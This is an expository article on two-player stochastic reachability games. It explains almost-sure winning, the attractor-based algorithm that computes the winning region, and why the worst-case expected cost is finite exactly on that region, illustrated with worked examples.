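# Almost-sure reachability in stochastic games and when the worst-case expected cost is finite

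## What is a stochastic reachability game, and what does it cost to play?

A stochastic reachability game is a mathematical model in which two opposing players and chance move a token through a set of states. One player, the controller, wants the token to reach a target. The other, the opponent, wants to keep it away or, failing that, to make the cost of reaching the target as high as possible. Computer scientists use these games to analyse systems, such as communication protocols and electricity grids, that must work in environments their designers do not control. Game theorists and control engineers developed much the same model in other ways.

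For any starting state, one can ask how likely the token is to reach the target and how much getting there costs on average. *Verification and Control of Turn-Based Probabilistic Real-Time Games* (2019) treats these as the two fundamental properties of such a model. They are mostly separate, but they are linked in a finite game with non-negative costs where a play that never reaches the target has infinite cost. In such a game, the controller can keep the worst-case expected cost finite from exactly those states from which it can force the token to reach the target with probability one.

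The opponent can represent several parties, uncertainty about probabilities, or a single person. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues ask, for instance, whether two nodes of a network can make a protocol finish within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever two other nodes do. They reduce this to a two-player game by treating the cooperating nodes as one player and everybody else as the other. A finite game can still be large, and their model of a local electricity grid with seven households has more than six million states. In *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) mention games as a cautious way to model a one-player problem whose probabilities nobody knows precisely. In *Should Sports Professionals Consider Their Adversary's Strategy?* (2023), a case study of match play in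 golf, the opponent is a person.

### Where the model comes from

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. The players collect payments at each step, and their actions affect how the state changes. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* explains that play in Shapley's model ends with probability one, so there was no need to decide what an endless play is worth.

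In *Recursive Games*, Hugh Everett (1955) studied games that pay out only at the end of play and may never end. The paper was presented at a Princeton conference in 1955 and published in 1957. The definition of such a game has to specify what the players get if play never ends. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Recursive game*, this choice is essential, and endless plays make recursive games generally harder to study than Shapley's.

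Operations researchers started instead from the stochastic shortest path problem, in which a single decision maker incurs a cost at each step and tries to bring a partly random system to a destination at the lowest expected cost. Such a problem, with one player and chance, is a Markov decision process. Patek and Bertsekas added an adversary in *Stochastic shortest path games* (1999). One player tries to bring the system to a terminal state at the lowest expected cost, and the other tries to raise that cost. Anne Condon had already defined a simpler model for computer science in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). Her "simple stochastic game" is a directed graph whose vertices belong to a maximising player, a minimising player or chance, with two final vertices, one for each player's win. Steps have no cost, and the question is which player is more likely to win.

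### States, moves and a small example

In a turn-based game, at most one player has a choice at any moment. (Games with simultaneous moves need a more delicate theory.) *Simple Stochastic Games* (Zielonka, 2018) divides a finite set of states into three groups. The controller picks the next state in the first group, the opponent picks it in the second, and a fixed probability distribution determines it in the third. Every state has at least one successor, so a play is always an infinite sequence of states. The play continues after it reaches the target, but nothing after that counts.

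Both players see the whole course of play, including each other's moves. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) calls this perfect information. It also gives the field's nickname for the model, the "2½-player game", which counts chance as half a player. The names of the two full players vary widely between papers. The controller is often called Min in work on costs and Max in work on probabilities, so two papers about the same game can seem to disagree.

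The following game is small enough to solve by hand.

| State | Who chooses | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | controller | "safe", cost 1: then the target with probability 1/2, *o* with probability 1/2 |
| | | "risky", cost 1: then the target with probability 9/10, *D* with probability 1/10 |
| *o* | opponent | back to *s*, at a cost of either 1 or 3 |
| *D* | nobody | the token stays in *D* for ever, free of charge |

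Strictly speaking, each move at *s* leads to its own chance state, and the random step out of that state has cost zero. Chen and colleagues, like Baier and colleagues, omit these extra states and attach the probabilities to the moves, which changes only how the game is written down.

### Strategies and the probabilities they produce

A strategy specifies one player's next move, or a probability for each available move, after every history. A history is a finite sequence of states ending where that player has to move. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. For example, "always safe" is memoryless, but "safe on the first three visits to *s*, then risky" isn't, because it depends on the number of earlier visits to *s*.

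Once both players have fixed their strategies, only chance is left, and every event in the game has a definite probability. Zielonka's construction defines these probabilities using histories. The set of all infinite plays that begin with a given history is called a cylinder, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that history. A step chosen by a player's strategy contributes a factor of 1, and a step decided by chance contributes its own probability. For example, if the controller always plays safe, the plays that begin at *s*, go to *o*, return to *s* and then hit the target have probability 1/2 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/4. The cylinder probabilities uniquely determine the probabilities of more complicated events.

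Arrival is one of these events. Under "always safe" the token can arrive on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on, and these cases exclude one another. The probability of arrival is therefore

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

### Probability one is not certainty

The rules still allow a play in which the token goes from *s* to *o* and back forever, and so never arrives.

Somebody who tosses a fair coin until it shows heads is in the same position. The chance that the first *n* tosses are all tails is 1/2ⁿ. An endless run of tails therefore has probability at most 1/2ⁿ for every *n*, so its probability is zero. Heads will come with probability one, but not with certainty, because the endless run of tails is still a possible sequence.

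This is more than hair-splitting. de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, separate three grades of winning:

- The controller wins *surely* from a state if some strategy brings every possible play to the target, whatever the opponent does.
- The controller wins *almost surely* if some strategy reaches the target with probability one against every opponent strategy.
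- The controller wins *limit-surely* if, for every ε > 0, some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε against every opponent strategy.

De Alfaro and colleagues prove that a controller that can win surely can do so within a number of rounds no larger than the number of states. The coin example has no such bound, because any finite number of tosses has some chance of all coming up tails. The expected number of tosses up to and including the first heads is still finite, at 2.

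Sure winning is usually too strong a requirement in a game with chance, so almost-sure winning is the more useful notion. The winning region, *W*, is the set of states from which the controller can win almost surely. De Alfaro and colleagues show that limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide in finite turn-based games, so limit-sure winning needs little attention for now. In these games, if the controller can bring the probability of winning as close to one as desired, some single strategy wins with probability one. In turn-based games without chance, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning are all equivalent.

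The figure that lies behind these grades is the reachability value of a state, the highest probability of arrival that the controller can guarantee:

sup over controller strategies σ of inf over opponent strategies τ of Pr(the token reaches the target under σ and τ).

The expression, read from left to right, means that the controller chooses a strategy first and the opponent then chooses the reply that is worst for the controller. Baier and colleagues note that both players can attain the value in these games with memoryless, deterministic strategies.

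### The price of a play that never arrives

Every move has a cost, which is zero or positive. The cost of a play is the sum of the costs of its moves up to the first arrival at the target. (Chen and colleagues put the costs on states, and remark that an extra state for each move translates one version into the other.)

For plays that never reach the target, adding up the costs can give an absurd answer. Suppose the controller plays risky once and the token falls into *D*. The total cost stays at 1 forever, since staying in *D* is free. This play would then cost the same as one that reaches the target on the first attempt, and less than one that reaches it on the second.

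The infinite-charge convention removes the absurdity. A play that never reaches the target costs infinity, whatever it paid along the way:

- *C*(play) = the sum of the costs before the first arrival, if the play reaches the target;
- *C*(play) = ∞, if it does not.

Chen and colleagues find an infinite charge for missing the target natural when the goal is, for example, to minimise the expected time until an algorithm completes, because an algorithm that never finishes should not count as fast. They also define two other charges for other purposes. *To Reach or not to Reach?* (2014) uses the infinite charge in games without chance and explains it as an order of priorities, in which the player who pays must put reaching the target ahead of keeping the cost low.

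Under this convention, the expected cost is infinite if the plays that miss the target have any positive probability, even one in a billion. Plays of infinite cost don't affect the average if their total probability is zero, as with the endless shuttle between *s* and *o* under "always safe".

The expected-cost value of a state is the lowest expected cost that the controller can guarantee:

*v* = inf over controller strategies σ of sup over opponent strategies τ of E[*C*] under σ and τ.

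A single controller strategy has to work against every opponent strategy, including one designed with full knowledge of the controller's. Letting the controller see the opponent's strategy before choosing its own seems a weaker requirement, but Chen and colleagues rely on a general theorem that zero-sum stochastic games of this kind have the same value in either order. The definition assumes nothing about the opponent's skill or motives, and a bound that holds against the worst opponent also holds against any other.

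### Solving the example

Suppose the controller always plays safe and the opponent always picks the expensive way back. Write *v*(*s*) and *v*(*o*) for the expected costs from the two states. From *s* the controller pays 1 and lands in *o* half the time. From *o* the token goes back to *s* at a cost of 3. So

*v*(*s*) = 1 + ½ · *v*(*o*)

*v*(*o*) = 3 + *v*(*s*).

Put the second line into the first and *v*(*s*) = 2.5 + ½ · *v*(*s*), which gives *v*(*s*) = 5 and *v*(*o*) = 8.

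The two equations also hold if both values are infinite, since one plus half of infinity is still infinity, so solving them gives the right answer only if we already know it is finite. Here we can show this by counting moves directly. Under "always safe", the token on average leaves *s* twice, as with the coin, and passes through *o* once. Two moves at cost 1 and one at cost 3 give an expected cost of 5.

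The same count shows that no opponent strategy can force a higher expected cost, because the opponent chooses only the cost of each return, which is at most 3. If the opponent always chose the lower-cost return, the controller's expected cost would fall to 3. If the opponent flipped a fair coin to choose between the two returns, it would be 4.

The risky move succeeds at once with probability 0.9, for a total cost of 1, the lowest possible in this game. With probability 0.1 the token moves to *D* and the charge is infinite, so the expected cost is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · ∞ = ∞. Delaying the risky move does not help, because even a controller who plays safe a thousand times first has a tiny probability of still having to make the risky move and ending up in *D*, which makes the expected cost infinite. Randomising between the two moves fails for the same reason. Against an opponent who always charges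 3, every controller strategy therefore has an expected cost of either exactly 5 or infinity. The opponent can guarantee an expected cost of at least 5 and the controller can guarantee at most 5, so the value at *s* is 5 regardless of who commits to a strategy first.

The 5 is a worst case over the opponent's choices and an average over luck. When both players play optimally, the trip from *s* costs 1 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on in steps of 4, so the cost of a single play has no upper bound. Someone who had to make the trip only once, and who saw the dead end as a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, might sensibly prefer "risky". Assigning an infinite cost to failing to arrive excludes that preference by definition, so it suits problems where failure is unacceptable.

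### One more move for the opponent

Suppose we change one rule so that the opponent may also keep the token at *o* as many times as they like. Under the infinite-charge convention, the cost of each stay doesn't matter, because staying forever makes the total cost infinite anyway.

"Safe" sends the token to *o* half the time, and the opponent can now keep it there forever, so the move's guaranteed probability of reaching the target falls from 1 to 1/2. "Risky" never passes through *o*, so the new rule does not affect it, and it still succeeds with probability 9/10. Mixing the two moves at random gives a probability in between. The reachability value at *s* is now 9/10, and the controller's best move has changed from "safe" to "risky".

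Adding the stay move raises the expected-cost value at *s* from 5 to infinity. Whatever the controller does at the first move, the token has probability at least 1/10 of never reaching the target against an opponent who stays, so the expected cost is infinite. In the original game, *s* and *o* belonged to *W* along with the target, and both had finite values. The stay move removes both states from *W* and makes their values infinite.

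| | Guaranteed probability from *s* | Expected-cost value at *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | 5 |
| Opponent may stay at *o* | 0.9 | ∞ |

Of the two measures, only the probability of reaching the target distinguishes the controller's moves at *s* in the changed game. It is 0.9 for the risky move and 0.5 for the other, while the expected cost of both is infinite. Raising the risky move's chance of success from 9/10 to 999/1000 would raise the reachability value to 0.999, but the expected-cost value would stay infinite.

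## How are the states found from which the target can be forced with probability one?

In a game with chance, working outwards from the target can miss part of the winning region *W*. This method adds a state only when the controller can make certain that the next state is already in the set, so it finds only the states from which the controller can surely reach the target, and leaves out those from which the controller can do so only almost surely. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a state from which chance moves the token to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The state belongs to *W*, but the method never adds it because, as with the repeated coin toss, no single step is certain to succeed.

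The standard algorithm starts with all the states and deletes those from which the opponent can give the token a positive probability of never reaching the target. The remaining states form *W*.

### The algorithm

A player's positive attractor to a set of states contains every state from which that player can reach the set with probability above zero, whatever the other player does. A backward search finds it by starting with the set itself and adding states by the following rules until no more qualify.

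| Who moves at the state | It joins the controller's attractor if | It joins the opponent's attractor if |
|---|---|---|
| controller | some successor is already in | all successors are already in |
| opponent | all successors are already in | some successor is already in |
| chance | some successor is already in | some successor is already in |

In both columns, a chance state needs only one suitable successor, because a single branch is enough for a positive probability. Chance states are therefore treated like states of the player doing the attracting.

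The algorithm alternates between the two attractors:

1. Compute the controller's positive attractor to the target. Call the states outside it *C*.
2. If *C* is empty, stop. The states that are left form *W*.
3. Otherwise compute the opponent's positive attractor to *C*, delete all of it, and return to step 1 with the smaller game.

Once the token is in *C*, the opponent can keep it there forever, so it never reaches the target. A controller or chance state in *C* has no successor in the controller's attractor, since it would otherwise belong to the attractor itself. An opponent state in *C* has at least one successor in *C*, which the opponent can choose.

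From the other states that step 3 deletes, the opponent can only guarantee that the token enters *C* with some positive probability, which may be small. That is still enough to rule out reaching the target with probability one.

Deletion always leaves a proper game. A remaining opponent or chance state keeps all its successors, because a single deleted successor would have put it in the opponent's attractor. A remaining controller state keeps at least one successor but may lose others, so the algorithm has to repeat its steps.

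### Three runs

In the running example, the two moves at *s* lead to two chance states, *safe* and *risky*. The controller's attractor starts with the target, then adds both chance states, then *s*, then *o*, whose only successor is *s*. That leaves *C* = {*D*}. The opponent's attractor to *D* includes *risky*, which leads to *D* with probability 1/10, but not *s*, where the controller can still choose *safe*. So the algorithm deletes *D* and *risky*. On the second pass, the controller's attractor contains all the remaining states, so *W* consists of the target, *s*, *o* and *safe*.

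Now suppose the opponent can stay at *o*. Then *o* never joins the controller's attractor, because an opponent state joins only after all its successors have, and *o* is one of its own successors. So *C* = {*o*, *D*}. The opponent's attractor adds *safe*, which has a branch to *o*, and *risky*, which has a branch to *D*. It then adds *s*, whose only successors are *safe* and *risky*, leaving only the target.

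One round of deletion was enough in both games, but it is not always enough. Bertrand and colleagues show this with a smaller game that has no opponent. At *u* the controller may wait, which leaves the token at *u*, or gamble, which moves the token to a chance state *c*. From *c* the token goes to the target or to a dead end *d*, with probability 1/2 each.

In the first round, *C* = {*d*}, and the algorithm deletes *d* and *c*. It keeps *u* because the controller can avoid *c* by waiting. In the second round, waiting is the only move left at *u*, so the controller cannot reach the target from there. Now *C* = {*u*}, and the algorithm deletes *u*. From *u*, the controller can stay out of danger or have a chance of reaching the target, but not both.

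Copies of this game can form a chain of waiting states *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₖ, each with its own gamble. A failed gamble at *u*₁ leads to the dead end, and a failed gamble at any later state leads to the waiting state before it. The first round deletes the dead end and the gamble at *u*₁, the second deletes *u*₁ and the gamble at *u*₂, and so on.

From *u*ₖ the controller can gamble up to *k* times, so it reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ. With *k* = 30 the game has 62 states and this probability is above 0.999999999. The algorithm correctly deletes *u*₃₀ in its 31st round because the probability is still less than 1. A numerical method that rounded this probability to eight decimal places would get 1 and wrongly put *u*₃₀ in *W*.

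### The same thing as a nested fixed point

The whole procedure fits into one formula. For two sets of states *X* and *Y*, let *F*(*X*, *Y*) contain

- the target;
- every controller state with some successor in *Y*;
- every opponent state with all its successors in *Y*;
- every chance state with some successor in *Y* and all its successors in *X*.

Then

*W* = ν*X*. μ*Y*. *F*(*X*, *Y*).

The symbol μ stands for the smallest set *Y* that satisfies *Y* = *F*(*X*, *Y*). The same attractor search finds it, starting with the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes. The symbol ν stands for the largest set *X* that the inner calculation returns unchanged. The search for *X* starts with all states and repeatedly replaces *X* with the result of the inner calculation until the set stops shrinking.

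Only the line for chance states uses both *X* and *Y*. At least one branch must lead into *Y*, so that play can make progress, and every branch must stay in *X*, the region still under consideration. In the waiting game, the first inner calculation returns the target, *c* and *u*. In the second, *c* fails because its branch to *d* now leads outside *X*, and *u* fails with it. The formula removes states in a slightly different order from the attractor version but ends with the same set.

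De Alfaro and colleagues characterise *W* in a way that also covers simultaneous moves. *W* is the largest set *U* such that the controller can keep play inside *U* for ever, and the opponent cannot confine play to the part of *U* outside the target, even when the controller uses only moves that never leave *U*.

### Why every surviving state wins

The last pass of the algorithm gives a winning strategy. Each state in *W* has a rank, the number of the layer in which it joined the controller's attractor during that pass. The target has rank 0. In the running example, the chance state *safe* has rank 1, *s* has rank 2 and *o* has rank 3.

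The rules for joining determine how the rank can change at each step. A controller state has at least one successor of lower rank. Every successor of an opponent state has lower rank, so the rank falls whatever the opponent chooses. A chance state has at least one successor of lower rank, and its other successors all lie in *W*, though they may have higher rank.

The controller's strategy is to pick one successor of lower rank at each of its states and to move there on every visit. This strategy is memoryless and uses no randomness. Let *k* be the highest rank in *W*, and *p* the smallest probability on any branch inside *W*. Whatever the opponent does, the token stays in *W*, and at each step before arrival its rank falls with probability at least *p*. At most *k* falls in a row bring it to the target. So from any state in *W*,

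Pr(arrival within *k* steps) ≥ *p*ᵏ.

If the token has not arrived after *k* steps, it is still somewhere in *W*, and the same bound applies afresh. Hence

Pr(no arrival within *j* · *k* steps) ≤ (1 − *p*ᵏ)ʲ,

which tends to zero as *j* grows. The target is therefore reached with probability one. The opponent may remember the whole history of play and choose its moves at random, and the bound still holds. Zielonka proves the bound for games in which only the opponent and chance have moves, which is exactly the situation once the controller has settled on a memoryless strategy.

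In the running example, *k* = 3 and *p* = 1/2, so the bound on the probability of failure after 3*j* steps is (7/8)ʲ. The exact probability from *o* is (1/2)ʲ, because only one of the three steps from *o* to the target involves chance. The bound is loose, but it still tends to zero as *j* grows because 7/8 is below one.

Staying in *W*, where every state has value one, does not guarantee that the controller reaches the target. Bertrand and colleagues describe a state where the controller can move the token either to the target or to a neighbour, from which it comes straight back. Both states have value one, but a controller that always chooses the neighbour never reaches the target. Choosing rank-lowering moves avoids such detours. De Alfaro and colleagues instead have the controller choose uniformly at random among all the moves that are certain to stay in *W*, so it takes a rank-lowering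 move often enough to reach the target with probability one.

### Why no deleted state wins

The opponent's strategy comes from the rounds of deletion. At an opponent state in the set *C* of some round, the opponent moves to another state of that *C*. At any other deleted opponent state, it moves one layer closer to the *C* of the round in which the state was deleted. This strategy, too, is memoryless and uses no randomness.

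From a state deleted in the first round, the token enters the first *C* with positive probability and then never leaves it, so it reaches the target with probability below one.

Once the token is in the *C* of a later round, it stays there forever if the controller uses only moves still available in the smaller game. The controller can leave *C* only by a move that the algorithm has already removed, and every such move leads to a state deleted in an earlier round, from which the opponent can stop the token with positive probability. At *u*, the controller must choose between staying forever and taking this risk. From a deleted state outside *C*, there is a positive probability that the token either moves down through the layers into *C* or leaves for a state deleted earlier. By induction over the rounds, the probability of reaching the target is below one from every deleted state.

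The argument also shows how far below one. Let *p* now be the smallest probability on any branch in the whole game, and *r* the number of chance states outside *W*. To stop the token, the opponent needs at most one unlucky branch at each of those *r* states. The token therefore misses the target with probability at least *p*ʳ, and so

value of every state outside *W* ≤ 1 − *p*ʳ.

The chain of gambles meets this bound exactly. It has *k* chance states, each with branches of probability 1/2, and the controller at *u*ₖ misses the target with probability 1/2ᵏ.

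A finite turn-based game therefore has no states with value one outside *W*, so limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide in these games. De Alfaro and colleagues prove differently that values outside *W* are below one. Once the opponent commits to its memoryless strategy, the controller faces a one-player problem with finitely many states, which always has a best strategy. From a state outside *W*, that strategy reaches the target with probability below one, so no sequence of strategies can have probabilities that approach one.

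From each state, therefore, either the controller has a strategy that wins almost surely, or the opponent has a single strategy that prevents this against every controller strategy. This property, called qualitative determinacy, does not extend to sure winning. Chatterjee and Henzinger point out in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* that a turn-based game with chance can have states from which neither player wins surely. The state *s* of the running example is one of them, because the controller cannot rule out play that alternates between *s* and *o* forever, and the opponent cannot force it.

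If the controller has a positive probability of success from every state of a game, then every state has value one, because *C* is empty on the first pass and the algorithm stops with every state in *W*. Zielonka sets this consequence as an exercise.

### Only the possible branches matter

The algorithm checks only whether a branch exists, not how likely it is. De Alfaro and colleagues describe this with a three-valued model, in which it is enough to know whether each transition has probability zero, one or something in between.

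In the running example, *s* would still belong to *W* if the safe move succeeded with probability one in a million instead of 1/2, although the controller would need far more attempts. The chance state *risky* would join *W* if its branch to *D* were removed, but not if that branch were only made less likely.

When modelling a real system, wrong estimates of the probabilities do not change *W*, provided that the model contains exactly the branches that are possible. But leaving out a single branch because it looks negligible can put states into *W* that do not belong there. The reachability value does depend on the actual probabilities, and a very rare branch usually changes it very little.

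### How long the calculation takes

Let the game have *n* states and *m* edges, where an edge is a possible step from one state to another. An attractor search takes time proportional to *m* because it needs to look at each edge only once. For each state that needs all its successors in the set, the program keeps a count of the successors still missing, lowers the count when one joins, and adds the state when the count reaches zero.

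Every round except the last deletes at least one state, and the target always survives, so there are at most *n* rounds. Bertrand and colleagues therefore give a running time of O(*n* · *m*), or at most a constant multiple of *n* · *m* for large games. In the chain of gambles, the number of rounds does grow in proportion to the number of states.

A faster method translates the game into one without chance. *Simple stochastic parity games* (Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger, 2003) showed how to do this for a broad class of games. For reachability, the result is a Büchi game, a deterministic game that the controller wins if play visits a marked set of states infinitely often. The target becomes a marked state that the token never leaves, so reaching it once is enough to win.

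Each chance state gives way to a small exchange between the players. The survey by Chatterjee and Henzinger draws the construction for a more general winning condition, and for reachability it can shrink to a choice by the opponent between two options:

- the opponent lets the controller pick the branch;
- the opponent picks the branch itself, and the token passes through a marked state on the way.

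The marked state compensates the controller for bad luck. The controller wins if it visits this state infinitely often, so picking the unlucky branch a few times does not make the opponent lose, but having to pick it forever does. In the original game, such endless bad luck would have probability zero.

In the running example, if the controller plays the risky move, the opponent picks *D*. This produces one marked visit, but the token then stays in *D* forever and the controller loses. If the controller always plays the safe move, the opponent can pick *o*, which produces a marked visit and returns the token to *s*. The opponent must pick *o* every time, because if it ever lets the controller pick, the controller picks the target. So the controller wins the new game from *s* with certainty, just as it wins the old one with probability one.

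The general proof is similar. From a state in *W*, the controller lowers the rank whenever it has the choice. If the opponent picks branches infinitely often, the controller gets infinitely many marked visits, and if the opponent eventually stops, the rank falls until the token reaches the target. From a state outside *W*, the opponent picks branches only to steer the token into one of the sets *C*, which takes finitely many picks.

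The new game is larger only by a constant factor, so any faster algorithm for Büchi games also finds *W* faster. The long-standing method for Büchi games took O(*n* · *m*) time, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger (2011), in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*, reduced this to O(*n*²) (the two earlier works are with Thomas Henzinger). The older method searches the whole graph again after each deletion, while theirs uses a hierarchy of smaller graphs to find the next states to delete. The gain is largest when states have many successors. In a game with 1,000 states and 500 successors for each, *n* · *m* is 500 million and *n*² is one million, though constant factors also affect the running time.

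The same paper considers systems still being designed, where engineers keep adding or removing options for the controller. For Büchi games without chance, its algorithms update the winning set after each insertion, or after each deletion, in O(*n*) time on average over a long sequence of such changes.

### When only one player has choices

Without an opponent, the game is a Markov decision process, and a state belongs to *W* if *some* controller strategy reaches the target with probability one. The same algorithm works, and it can still need several rounds, as the waiting game and the chain of gambles showed. For this case, Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger compare their O(*n*²) bound with an older one, the smaller of *m*^1.5 and *m* · *n*^(2/3). The new bound is better when *m* exceeds *n*^(4/3), and the older one is better for games with fewer edges.

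Even this one-player problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and computer scientists do not expect parallel computers to speed it up dramatically. Bertrand and colleagues present a proof that turns a logical circuit into a decision process. An OR gate becomes a state where the controller chooses which input to follow. An AND gate becomes a chance state that leads to each of its two inputs with probability 1/2. The circuit's true inputs become targets, and its false inputs become dead ends. A gate outputs "true" exactly when its state is in *W*, because if either input to an AND gate is false, there is a positive probability of moving to a state from which the controller cannot guarantee reaching a target.

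If instead only the opponent and chance have moves, a state belongs to *W* when *every* strategy reaches the target with probability one. The difference between "some" and "every" matters in a state where a player can either wait or take a gamble that leads to the target or back to the same state. Always gambling reaches the target with probability one, while always waiting never reaches it. The state is therefore in *W* if the player is the controller, but not if the player is the opponent.

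One round is enough when the controller has no choices. Deletion can remove successors only from controller states, and here no controller state has a successor it could lose. The surviving states therefore keep their ranks from the first pass, and *C* would be empty on the second pass. De Alfaro and colleagues accordingly cite linear-time algorithms for this case.

The linear-time case also gives a quick way to check a proposed solution of the full game. Deleting every controller move that a given memoryless strategy does not use leaves only the opponent and chance to affect the play. A single round then finds the states from which the strategy reaches the target with probability one.

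## Why is the worst-case expected cost finite exactly at those states?

The algorithm that finds *W* never looks at a cost, yet it also finds the states from which the controller can keep the worst-case expected cost finite. They are the same states. In a finite turn-based game with non-negative costs, where a play that never reaches the target costs infinity,

*v*(*s*) < ∞ if and only if *s* is in *W*.

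Only the argument for states inside *W* assumes that the game has finitely many states. Outside *W*, the infinite charge for missing the target makes the value infinite. Inside *W*, the controller can keep the probability of missing the target at zero, so the charge adds nothing to the expected cost. That cost stays finite because, with finitely many states, the token repeatedly has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the target.

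### Outside *W*, the value is infinite

By the definition of *W*, if the game starts outside *W*, the opponent can answer every controller strategy with a reply that makes the token miss the target with some probability *q* > 0. The plays that miss cost more than any number *M*, so the expected cost is at least *q* · *M* for every *M*. Since *q* is positive, the expected cost is infinite, and the controller cannot guarantee any finite expected cost.

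This argument does not depend on the costs of individual moves, so the value would be infinite even if every move were free. In the chain of gambles with *k* = 30, the controller at *u*₃₀ misses the target with probability less than one in a billion, but the value there is still infinite.

So far the opponent has chosen its strategy knowing the controller's, but it can also commit first. The deletion algorithm produces a single memoryless opponent strategy under which every controller strategy has a positive probability of missing the target. Even if the opponent announces this strategy before play begins, the controller's best reply has an infinite expected cost.

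Inside *W*, hearing the opponent's strategy first cannot hurt the controller, which can ignore it and use the strategy it would have announced itself. So if the value is finite when the controller commits first, it is also finite when the opponent commits first. The order of commitment never affects whether the value is finite. The general theorem that Chen and colleagues rely on also implies that the two values are equal when they are finite.

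### Inside *W*, the value is finite

Even when a strategy reaches the target with probability one, the token may take so long to arrive in some plays that the expected cost is infinite. The proof has to rule this out for all opponent strategies at once.

Let *n* be the number of states in *W*, *p* the smallest probability on any branch inside *W*, and *c* the largest cost of any move there.

1. **Find a chance of success that holds everywhere.** The controller uses the memoryless, rank-lowering strategy from the previous section. The highest rank is at most *n* − 1, so from every state in *W* the token arrives within *n* steps with probability at least *p*ⁿ.

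2. **Repeat the attempt.** As before, the probability that the token has still not arrived after *j* blocks of *n* steps is at most (1 − *p*ⁿ)ʲ. An opponent with a memory cannot break this bound, because whatever it does after a failed block is also a possible strategy for a new game that starts at the current state.

3. **Add up the blocks.** The token may need the first block for certain, the second with probability at most 1 − *p*ⁿ, the third with probability at most (1 − *p*ⁿ)², and so on. The expected number of blocks is therefore at most

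   1 + (1 − *p*ⁿ) + (1 − *p*ⁿ)² + … = 1/*p*ⁿ.

Each block has *n* steps, and each step costs at most *c*. Hence

expected number of steps ≤ *n*/*p*ⁿ,

expected cost ≤ *c* · *n*/*p*ⁿ.

Neither bound depends on the opponent's strategy, so one fixed number bounds the expected cost against every opponent strategy. The value is the supremum of these expected costs, so it is finite too. A separate finite bound for each strategy would not be enough, because the supremum of infinitely many finite numbers can be infinite.

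The same reasoning shows that a coin that lands heads with probability *q* takes 1/*q* tosses on average to show its first heads. The only difference in the game is that the opponent can influence the chance of success in each block, but can never push that chance below *p*ⁿ.

Much the same bound applies to proper strategies in dynamic programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, call a memoryless strategy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every state. They note in the appendix that, in a problem with *n* states, this is equivalent to having a positive probability of arrival within *n* steps from every state. The lecture notes *Stochastic shortest path problems* define ρ as the largest probability, over all starting states, that the system has not arrived after *n* steps. If ρ is below one, adding up the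 blocks as before gives an expected time of at most *n*/(1 − ρ).

*Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) uses the same geometric series for certain systems with infinitely many states and no players. In these systems, the token keeps returning to a finite set of states. The average time between visits is below a fixed limit, and at each visit the token has at least a fixed chance of finishing.

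### How close the bound comes

In the running example, *n* = 4, *p* = 1/2 and *c* = 3. If the random move out of *safe* counts as a separate step, the bound compares with the true worst-case figures as follows.

| | From *s* | From *o* | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of steps | 5 | 6 | 64 |
| Expected cost | 5 | 8 | 192 |

The bound is far too high, mainly because it is computed as if every step were random, when only one of the three steps from *o* to the target is. The token reaches the target within those three steps with probability 1/2, but the proof guarantees a probability of only 1/16.

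A more careful count removes much of this slack. While its rank keeps falling, the token passes through each chance state at most once. If *W* contains *r* chance states, the token therefore needs at most *r* lucky branches. With *k* as the highest rank,

expected number of steps ≤ *k*/*p*ʳ.

In the example, *k* = 3 and *r* = 1, so the bound is 6, which is exactly the expected number of steps from *o*. The corresponding bound on the cost is 18, while the true value is 8. The bound is higher because it uses a cost of 3 for every step, but the controller's move at *s* costs only 1 and the step out of *safe* is free.

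In a game without chance states, *r* is zero and the bound becomes *k*. This agrees with the earlier result that if a controller can win surely, it can do so in at most as many steps as there are states.

Besides bounding the average cost, the argument shows that plays with very high cost are very rare, because the probability of failure shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each block. The cost of a trip from *s* has no upper limit, but it exceeds 40 only if the safe move fails at least ten times in a row, which happens with probability 1/1,024.

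### Finite can still mean enormous

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin until getting *n* heads in a row, and each toss costs 1. The state is the length of the current run of heads, and the target is a run of length *n*. Heads adds one to the run, and tails resets it to zero. Every state belongs to *W* because there is always some chance that the next *n* tosses are all heads.

Let *E*(*n*) be the expected number of tosses. To get *n* heads in a row, the player must first get *n* − 1 in a row and then toss once more. Half the time this toss shows heads and the game ends. Otherwise the player has to start again from nothing. So

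*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + ½ · *E*(*n*),

which rearranges to *E*(*n*) = 2 · *E*(*n* − 1) + 2. Starting from *E*(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and in general

*E*(*n*) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

In this game the highest rank is *n* and the smallest branch probability is 1/2, so the upper bound on the number of tosses is *n* · 2ⁿ.

| Heads in a row | Expected number of tosses | At one toss per second | Upper bound on tosses |
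|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 34 minutes | 10,240 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 24 days | 20,971,520 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 68 years | 32,212,254,720 |

The bound exceeds the true value by a factor of about *n*/2, which is small compared with the values themselves. The example also shows that no bound polynomial in the number of states could replace the exponential one.

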